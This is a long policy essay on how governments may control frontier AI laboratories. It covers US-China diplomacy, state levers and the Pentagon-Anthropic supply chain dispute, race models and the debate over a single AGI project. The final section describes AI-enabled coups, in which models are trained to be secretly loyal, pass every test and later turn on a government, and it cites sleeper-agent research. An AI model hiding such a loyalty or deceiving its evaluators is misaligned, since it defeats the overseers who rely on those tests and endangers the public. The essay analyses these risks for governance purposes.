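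Current diplomacy is at about that stage. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and that November the two governments agreed that humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. They held more talks in September 2026, which Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* as their first AI dialogue. Later that month, they agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

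Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included this in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips China rents abroad.

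Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

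Other governments want broader rules. In September, 20 countries and the European Union asked UN members to explore a new international institution for AI, but The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* notes that the United States, China and India didn't sign. Britain hopes to agree a safety pact when it hosts the G20 summit in November 2027, according to a Politico report that enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarises. Under both plans, governments would regulate AI but not build it together. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he seems very unlikely to give eight other countries access to an off switch for American data centres.

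## The view that states will take control of company laboratories by degrees

A government can leave the laboratories in private hands and still gain a good deal of control over frontier AI by taking over particular decisions, such as who may use a model or what the model may refuse to do. It doesn't need to found its own project or join an international one. Kalash argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts rather than a seizure, and by that definition he thinks the nationalisation of AI has already begun.

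Some researchers call this process soft nationalisation, in contrast to total nationalisation, in which the state owns the whole company. They forecast it for the United States but do not recommend it. Seizing the AI companies would bring huge lawsuits and ruin shareholders, and many officials believe America leads because its companies compete. A laboratory inside Google or Meta would also be hard to separate from the rest of the business. The researchers therefore expect officials to respond to each new scare with smaller measures, which will add up, and to seize a company only as a last resort. Claw Times reports that The Atlantic reached a similar conclusion after a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars, judging that full seizure is "in all likelihood not going to happen".

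The forecast is hard to prove wrong, because any government contract or regulation can be counted as a step towards nationalisation. Yet banks, airlines and drug companies are heavily regulated, and few people would call them nationalised. A more useful test is whether the company or the government gets its way when they disagree.

### What each lever does

| Lever | What a government can decide with it | What the company still decides |
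|---|---|---|
| Contracts | How its own staff may use the models it buys | What to sell to everyone else |
| Export controls | Which foreigners may use a model or buy chips | Domestic sales |
| Allocation of computing power | Which developers get scarce chips or public machines | What to train on them, unless conditions apply |
| Equity stakes | How to spend its share of the profits and, if it has votes or a veto, some company policy | Daily management |
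| Emergency production law | Whose orders a supplier fills first | What to do with its remaining capacity |
| Security vetting | Who may work on the most advanced systems | What those people work on |
| Licensing | Whether the company may train or release a model at all | Anything below the licensing threshold |

Contracts are the mildest means of state control because a company can turn them down. They become stronger if the government attaches general conditions to them. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes safety evaluations, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to its standards. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a reviewer objects that the plan's duties have to be introduced in sequence, and that OpenAI doesn't state what has to be in place first.

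A state can impose export controls on a company without its consent. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, for example, cut off foreign users from the company's two most capable models. American export rules often treat showing a technology to a foreign employee as an export, so an order like this can also limit who does the research.

A government can limit training runs by giving orders to the few cloud companies that supply computing power, or it can trade access to that power for something else. Kalash describes reports that India might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer that has used publicly funded computing.

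Of the levers states could use, Kalash is most interested in equity stakes. The US government already owns part of the chip-maker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. He thinks AI companies may come to welcome small public stakes as political insurance, since giving up a few per cent could cost them less than a break-up or a punitive law. He also sees the danger in these stakes, because a government that owns shares loses money when a safety rule lowers their value. If it owns 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a rule that lowers the company's value by a tenth costs the government $5 billion.

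Kalash's proposed public fund is meant to prevent this. No ministry that regulates or buys AI would run it, and the company would get no protection from competition law or liability and no promise of a rescue. These safeguards are sensible, but a stake that followed all of them would give the government money and almost no control. A "golden share", by contrast, lets the government veto major decisions, even though it may be worth nothing financially.

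The government can use the Defense Production Act for more than putting its own orders first. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. It is much less clear that the government could use the Act to force a company to make a version of a product that the company refuses to sell.

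Security vetting, which looks like a modest precaution and which most defence contractors accept, can give the state power over who does frontier research. If the leading researchers in a field all need clearances, an official can end someone's career at the frontier by withdrawing theirs, whatever the employer thinks.

Licensing gives a state the most control over a laboratory, because the state can then decide whether the work goes ahead. The Trump administration has avoided it. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that the president's order of 2 June 2026 expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models'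 hacking abilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

Anthropic restricted Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws in software, to selected partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that restricts a model this way has conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. This goes too far, because a chemical manufacturer can vet its customers without accepting that the state should run its factory. But restricting a model does make it harder for the company to argue that officials should not review its launches.

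The European Union's powers come closer to licensing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need advance approval, and the Commission can't stop a training run in the United States.

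### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The hardest American test of these levers so far began with a Pentagon contract. Anthropic signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed some of its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude, its AI model, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

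Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the next steps, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the administration calls him the Secretary of War), told his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term.

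The Pentagon backed the deadline by threatening either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms or to declare the company a risk to the military supply chain. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the armed forces can't do without Claude, while the second implies that no military supplier should use it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The Pentagon never carried out the first threat, but on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later, his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

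OpenAI meanwhile signed its own contract. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's limits, and he gave assurances that they remained in place. But Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* reports that the contract allows "all lawful purposes," which means OpenAI has agreed to any use the Pentagon considers legal, and that it restricts autonomous weapons and surveillance only where law or the department's own policy already does.

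Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One concerns the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the other, from 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation under the first law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. She permanently blocked that designation.

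On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic's warning that a possible military operation would breach its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the judges found this fear reasonable. The majority decided that the law does not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

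The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its models, so a defence secretary could use a similar argument against any company whose terms he disliked.

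On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on military projects, though contractors can use Claude in their work for other customers.

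Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, confirmed on the same day that he still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider restriction than the two the court described. The Pentagon had nevertheless used Anthropic's models during the war with Iran, after the talks collapsed.

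So far the government has been able to punish Anthropic but not to make it comply. The company kept its terms, though a smaller one might have given in, and the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from a competitor. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, but the contract itself was worth only about two days of its recent spending on computing and infrastructure. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing ever.

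### The voluntary accord and what followed

While it fought one laboratory in court, the administration made an agreement with the industry. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, so the title doesn't refer to machines that far exceed the best humans.)

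The accord fills one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- controls to monitor models during training and deployment, including for hacking and biological or chemical threats
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Each company could therefore choose an auditor and a test that suit it, unless the signatories agree on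 stricter rules at the regular meetings they have promised to hold. Those meetings carry a legal risk, since private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Michael, the official fighting Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

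The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force coordinates the department's AI cases, recommends priorities and serves as its contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review notes that prosecutors don't appear to need the task force's approval, but that the extra step tends to slow investigations and gives a company's lawyers another office to lobby.

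According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December and set target dates. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet.

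| Measure | What it requires of officials | What it requires of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Design tests and a voluntary framework | Nothing |
| September accord | Nothing | Promises without a penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate policy and write a report | Nothing |
| Justice Department task force | Notify it of AI cases when it asks | Nothing beyond existing law |
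| December milestones | Nothing | Target dates without a penalty |

The industry-wide measures are therefore all voluntary, while the two compulsory orders, on foreign access and on the supply chain, targeted only Anthropic. None of these measures or orders lets the government stop a training run. That is a serious gap if the main danger is that a system escapes control inside the laboratory, before anyone has decided to release it.

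Voluntary promises can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that said it would use an external auditor but never hired one would risk legal action, although neither remedy requires the audit to be done well.

Most binding AI rules in America come from individual states. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has new laws on validating AI auditors. The Justice Department's task force has absorbed an earlier task force that the administration set up to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of these rules may not last.

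Congress could replace the whole arrangement with a statute. It has been considering the FRONTIER Act, which, like the accord, would cover risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. The Congress elected on 3 November takes office in January 2027, and any bill the old one hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The party that controls a chamber also controls its committees, which can demand documents about the accord and the Pentagon's contracts. Congress could also use the next defence bill to require the Pentagon to show hostile intent before it labels an American company a supply chain risk. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the elections may affect what the public learns before they affect the law.

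### China's version

China also combines private laboratories with state direction, but its government has much stronger means of control. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose public service could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard specifies some of the tests. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

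China's 2023 rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so on paper the Chinese state also controls the release of models more tightly than their training. It is harder to know what officials ask of the laboratories in private.

The Chinese state also gains influence through small stakes in companies. In 2021 a firm with state owners bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, far more influence than a 1% stake normally brings. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024), a field experiment in China's venture capital and private equity market, found that the average firm disliked investors with government ties, mainly because it feared political interference, and that the best-performing firms disliked them most.

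Companies have been more receptive to government contracts. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies. Among those with police contracts, the companies given access to more government data later produced more commercial software. A state can thus steer an industry by making one kind of work more rewarding, without ordering anyone to do it.

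China differs most clearly from America in what happens to a company that resists. Both governments can put pressure on a company, but only the American one has to defend its actions before judges who might rule against it. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start and less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. In America, Anthropic sued the defence department and then carried out a record listing.

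Beijing's control has limits too, because it can't recall the open-weight models that several leading Chinese companies have already published.

### More accountable, or less?

On one reading of these developments, the public is finally getting some say. When Anthropic decides what soldiers may do with Claude, a private company is limiting a government that voters chose, and Michael reasonably argues that an army can't easily plan around a supplier's policies. Outside auditors and published deadlines, however weak, also give journalists and legislators something to check. Partial control can also be temporary. The American government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 and had sold its last shares by the end of 2013.

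On the less hopeful reading, the state and the companies are merging in a way that weakens the usual checks on both. A company normally answers to independent regulators, and a government normally needs a law before it can impose duties on anyone. If the company volunteers and the regulator is its partner, neither check has much effect. Kalash warns that a government can't credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm divisions between these roles. The Super Intelligence Force has no such divisions. Michael's department buys AI, and Ferguson's agency enforces consumer and competition law against the companies that sell it. Both men sit on a committee that answers to the president and his chief of staff.

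Secrecy makes this worse, because companies' safety tests are private and the government's new cyber tests are classified. Moving the work from companies to the government therefore doesn't help outsiders judge the results.

Reason argues for distrusting both sides and building the restraint into the technology. Developers would train models to respect people's liberty, so that no official or executive could turn them against the public. The Washington ruling shows how difficult this may be, because the judges accepted Claude's refusals as evidence that it was a security risk. If a government can exclude a model for refusing, developers have a strong reason to train models that comply.

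On the evidence of 2026, the less hopeful reading describes the American arrangements better. The accord rests on promises and personal relationships, and the officials who oversee it have other business with the companies. But the merger is far from complete, since Anthropic could still refuse, sue and win in one of two courts. The European approach is more accountable because legislators debated and published the rules, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Its weakness is that the most advanced laboratories are in countries where the Commission can't give orders.

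## One project or several: racing, security and concentrated power

Contracts, export orders and voluntary accords all leave several laboratories competing with one another. A government could instead merge them, or deliberately keep them apart. Supporters of a national or shared project think a merged effort could take more care because it would have no close domestic rival. Opponents think merging the laboratories would put far too much power in one place. The clearest case for merging is still a short mathematical model from 2013.

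### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore win the race with an unsafe system, putting everyone at risk.

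Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ shows how much ability matters compared with caution. If µ is small, the teams are so similar in ability that the least cautious one will probably win. If µ is large, a weak team gains little by being reckless.

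In the model, the teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep reducing safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

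Both teams would have done better to stay completely safe. Each would then have had a 50% chance of building a successful AI, instead of the 25% chance it has at the equilibrium.

In general, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. It falls as enmity (*e*) rises, because losing to a rival is then worse. It also falls as the number of teams (*n*) grows, because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the danger of its own system.

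These results assume that nobody knows anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
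| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Ignorance of the teams' capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. If it is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1, its lead allows a safety level of only 0.2. If it chose 0.3, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping nearly all its own precautions, and would still have a small chance of success.

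More teams usually mean more danger, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

Frontier laboratories are probably closer to the right-hand column than the left. They publish test results for their new models, though they know less about one another's unreleased systems, and the leading models are nearly equal in capability. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, that combination is dangerous. They suggest that merging groups is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and that building trust or sharing discoveries could reduce enmity. They admit that the secrecy their results favour could make it harder to build trust.

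Centralisation means merging a country's or bloc's frontier AI development into one project. The simplest argument for it is that a single team would have nobody to beat, so it would take every precaution. The argument holds only if the project has no serious rival abroad and its leaders don't want speed for some other reason.

### Who would bother to enter

That model fixes the number of teams from the start. Naudé and Dimitri (2020), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask instead which teams would choose to compete. They model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses.

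If a team invests *x* and its rival invests *y*, the team's chance of winning is *a* × *x*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the highest chance its technology allows and *b* measures how hard the research is. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning without expecting to lose money.

Suppose *a* is 0.8 for Alpha and 0.6 for Beta, *b* is 1 for both, and each unit of investment costs 10% of the prize. If Alpha invests 7 units, its chance of winning is 0.8 × 7/8, or 70%, and its costs are 70% of the prize, so it just breaks even. Beta then stays out, because even its first unit would cost 10% of the prize and bring less than a 7.5% chance of winning. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, so the race will never be very crowded.

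But if Alpha wants profit more than victory, it invests only 1.5 units. Beta then enters with 3.5 and has a 35% chance of winning, against Alpha's 20%. If this is right, a state project determined to win would drive out rivals that a profit-seeking company would leave room for.

Naudé and Dimitri were right that few organisations could compete, but more than one still does, probably because AI products earn money long before anyone reaches AGI. Their model allows for such a second prize, which makes teams invest more. Even a small field may be unsafe, since two teams were enough for a 50% chance of disaster in the race model.

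Naudé and Dimitri recommend that governments steer the race by buying AI only if it meets safety requirements, and by taxing the winner more heavily the less friendly its AGI is. In the example, Alpha would give up if it expected a tax of at least 87.5% of the prize. It is hard to see how a government would collect the tax from a company whose AGI had gone badly wrong, so the threat of the tax would have to deter companies beforehand.

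### What the models leave out

Neither model includes a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety. Suppose the law required the two teams in the race model to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, and inspectors could enforce it. Both would choose exactly 0.9, each would still win half the time, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%. The rule would provide much of the benefit of a merger without merging the teams. But it would be hard to measure safety well enough to enforce the rule, and to persuade a foreign rival to obey it.

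Teams might also compete to be safer. If customers can tell that one company's systems are more reliable, its precautions win business, so caution conflicts less with winning. Laboratories can also gain by finding faults in one another's models. But customers have little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would affect everyone equally.

The race model also ends with a single success or a single disaster, so builders can't learn from each other's mistakes as companies in real industries often do. After metal fatigue destroyed two British Comet airliners in 1954, a public inquiry explained the failures, and Boeing and Douglas could use its findings in their own jets. Having several builders makes this kind of learning possible, as long as the failures are small enough to survive.

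Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, adds repeated decisions, shared knowledge, audits and sanctions. In Young's model, developers repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and cooperation lasts only if they give the next round enough weight relative to the current one. That weight must be at least (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*), where *D* is the payoff from cheating, *C* the payoff from cooperating and *P* the payoff under punishment. If these are 10, 8 and 2, a weight of 0.25 is enough. If cheating might win the whole race, and this raises its payoff to 100, the weight must be about 0.94.

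So cooperation would be hardest to maintain when one breakthrough could end the contest. Young hopes to keep developers cooperating by having them share their models' weights and register training plans in advance. A developer would lose access to the shared work within 72 hours of a proven violation. Young's model sets the chance that an audit catches a cheating developer at 80%, which is a guess, because nobody has yet carried out such inspections.

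### Racing at home and racing China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest comparison of one project with several. It defines centralisation as either merging the existing Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. Most of the work is American, so in practice the American government would have to arrange centralisation.

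Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project would reduce racing within the West, but they doubt the reduction would be large, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could slow the race between separate companies. They also think competition on safety would offset some of the harm from racing.

They are less sure about the race with China. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might reach AGI sooner and have a longer lead, part of which it could use for a pause. Suppose the United States would otherwise reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If pooling cuts the American time to 18 months, the lead doubles to a year. But if China responds by merging its own projects and gets there in 24 months, the lead is back to six months, and everyone has had six months less to work on safety.

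The American project might not speed up, since a large government programme could be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, and a project founded to win a race might be hard to pause. Davidson and Hadshar therefore call the overall effect unclear, though their best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify.

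### Whether one vault is safer than three

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them, and closer support from the state. It would also be a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar expect that China would try harder, and sooner, to steal a national project's model weights. The project might even be easier to infiltrate if it grew large enough, as in their example, where one project with 1,000 employees replaces three laboratories with 100 each.

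They conclude that centralisation would make the weights harder to steal but would also give China more reason to try, and they don't know which effect would be larger. They are more confident that it would keep the weights from less capable thieves, such as criminal groups, because these groups wouldn't have the same extra reason to try.

Several readers thought this understated the advantage of a single project, because a thief needs to breach only the worst-protected laboratory. One supposed that an attack on a central project has a 50% chance of success, while attacks on three separate laboratories have a 33% chance each because the attackers must divide their efforts. The chance that at least one of the three attacks succeeds is then about 70%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound if the three laboratories have models of similar quality and independent defences.

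Hadshar and Davidson reply that security only needs to be good enough. They expect that the American government could raise two to five projects to the fourth level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps to the fifth. If it can, even the least secure laboratory might be secure enough, and the risk of theft would be a poor reason to merge the projects.

Another reader argued that the comparison should be between equally capable models, since China has the same reason to steal a given model whoever built it. The reply was that Beijing would take a decision to merge all the projects as a sign that Washington thinks AGI is what matters most and intends to dominate.

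### Power in one place

Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that centralisation would concentrate power, though they aren't sure by how much. Rival laboratories have experts who can recognise each other's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also forces them to sell good models cheaply, which lets the rest of the world use advanced AI. A single project would have no rivals to expose its misconduct or push down its prices, and it would probably be closer to the government than any one company is today.

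A reader objected that a monopolist would have a strong incentive to sell its models, because it could charge far more than a company with competitors. The reply was that the monopolist could sell its weaker models at a high price and keep the best ones for itself.

Careful design could help. For example, a central project might do only the basic training and safety tests, while more than five companies adapted and sold its models. A law could also forbid the project from advertising, buying media companies or lobbying politicians. But these safeguards depend on policy rather than competition, so a national project that ignored its own rules might lose nothing.

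This concern is decisive for Davidson and Hadshar, who think centralisation is probably harmful on balance. They hold this view tentatively, but they object more firmly to confidence in the opposite view: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

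They also don't accept that one project is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make money.

### The case for fewer projects

The most serious objection in the replies resembles Yudkowsky's argument about aggressors. Even if nobody is racing, each additional project is another chance to build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building one, the risk is about 10% with two projects and 26% with six. If attack is easier than defence, a good AI built three months earlier might offer little protection.

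One author replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve the problem. A laboratory that succeeded could share its solution, show that standard methods are dangerous, or leave the others without an excuse by proving that caution is commercially possible.

Suppose five projects each have an independent 40% chance of building an aligned AI. There is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1% chance that all five do. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single good AI can protect everyone, and much worse if a single bad one can ruin everything. The difference is smaller in practice, because real projects use similar methods and would tend to fail together. The author thought that good AIs would matter more than bad ones over the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons of mass destruction.

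His critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, and pointed out that customers had kept using models that plainly lied to them, because those models were more capable. A later comment, apparently by the same author, concedes part of this, saying that he has become more worried about racing and that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

A different reply, which other readers credit to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that centralisation would slow progress enormously. He compared AI with nuclear fusion. In his account, one group won most of the public money for half a century with a plan to build ever larger versions of a single design, the tokamak, and better designs may have gone undiscovered. Others in the discussion thought fusion had been held back only by the need for better magnets and computers. The Manhattan Project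 doesn't settle the question, because there was hardly any Western work on a bomb for it to centralise.

If Wentworth is right, a merger would reduce America's lead over China. It might also give everyone more time to make AI safe, so people who think AI is moving too fast could see the delay as a benefit. Davidson and Hadshar accept that this view is reasonable, but they would rather have a competent project that slows down at the right moment than an incompetent one that is slow throughout.

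A single project would also be easier to stop, since only one group of leaders would need to agree to a pause. A regulator with power over several companies could also impose a pause, but it would have to act on all of them at once.

Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% would care less about who controlled the AI than about whether anyone did, and would have a stronger reason to want a single, cautious project. Even then, merging the Western laboratories would be a mistake if it made China race harder or put someone careless in charge. One reader expected that any American project founded under President Trump would have a careless leader.

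### Taking power without followers

In March 1920, right-wing troops marched into Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant. The elected ministers fled. But workers across Germany went on strike, and officials in the ministries refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days because too few people were willing to run the country for him.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader who could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems that obeyed him alone would not have to persuade anyone. He could break a strike by automating the strikers' jobs, and later do without the allies who had helped him.

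The head of an AI company might seize power in stages. First he replaces his engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. He then tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, without any human employee knowing. That generation trains its successors to be loyal too. Eventually the army buys robots run by these models, which pass every test and later turn on the government. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so the idea isn't pure speculation. Nobody has shown that such a loyalty could survive several generations of training and a determined inspection.

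A head of state could act more openly. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief while the armed forces rushed to match a foreign rival. If the designers trained the robots to follow both the law and the president without specifying which came first, some robots would carry out an illegal order. The president could also fill the civil service with AI that put his instructions first, then use it to watch his opponents and spread propaganda.

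The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) covers three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army against the state, a private group could build its own robot forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the limits on his office. A coup wouldn't need the whole army, because in the past a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided they could stop the others from intervening.

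Company executives control how AI models are trained, while the army answers to a head of state, who usually doesn't train models. When several companies supply the government, someone plotting to seize power on either side needs help from the other. Rival companies also have the skill to detect a hidden loyalty in a model and a reason to report it. A single national project could give the same few people control of both the training and the army.

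Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its AI. An army with one supplier has a 10% chance of being wholly compromised. An army with three suppliers has a 27% chance that at least one part is compromised, but only a 0.1% chance that all of it is, so loyal forces are likely to remain to resist any betrayal.

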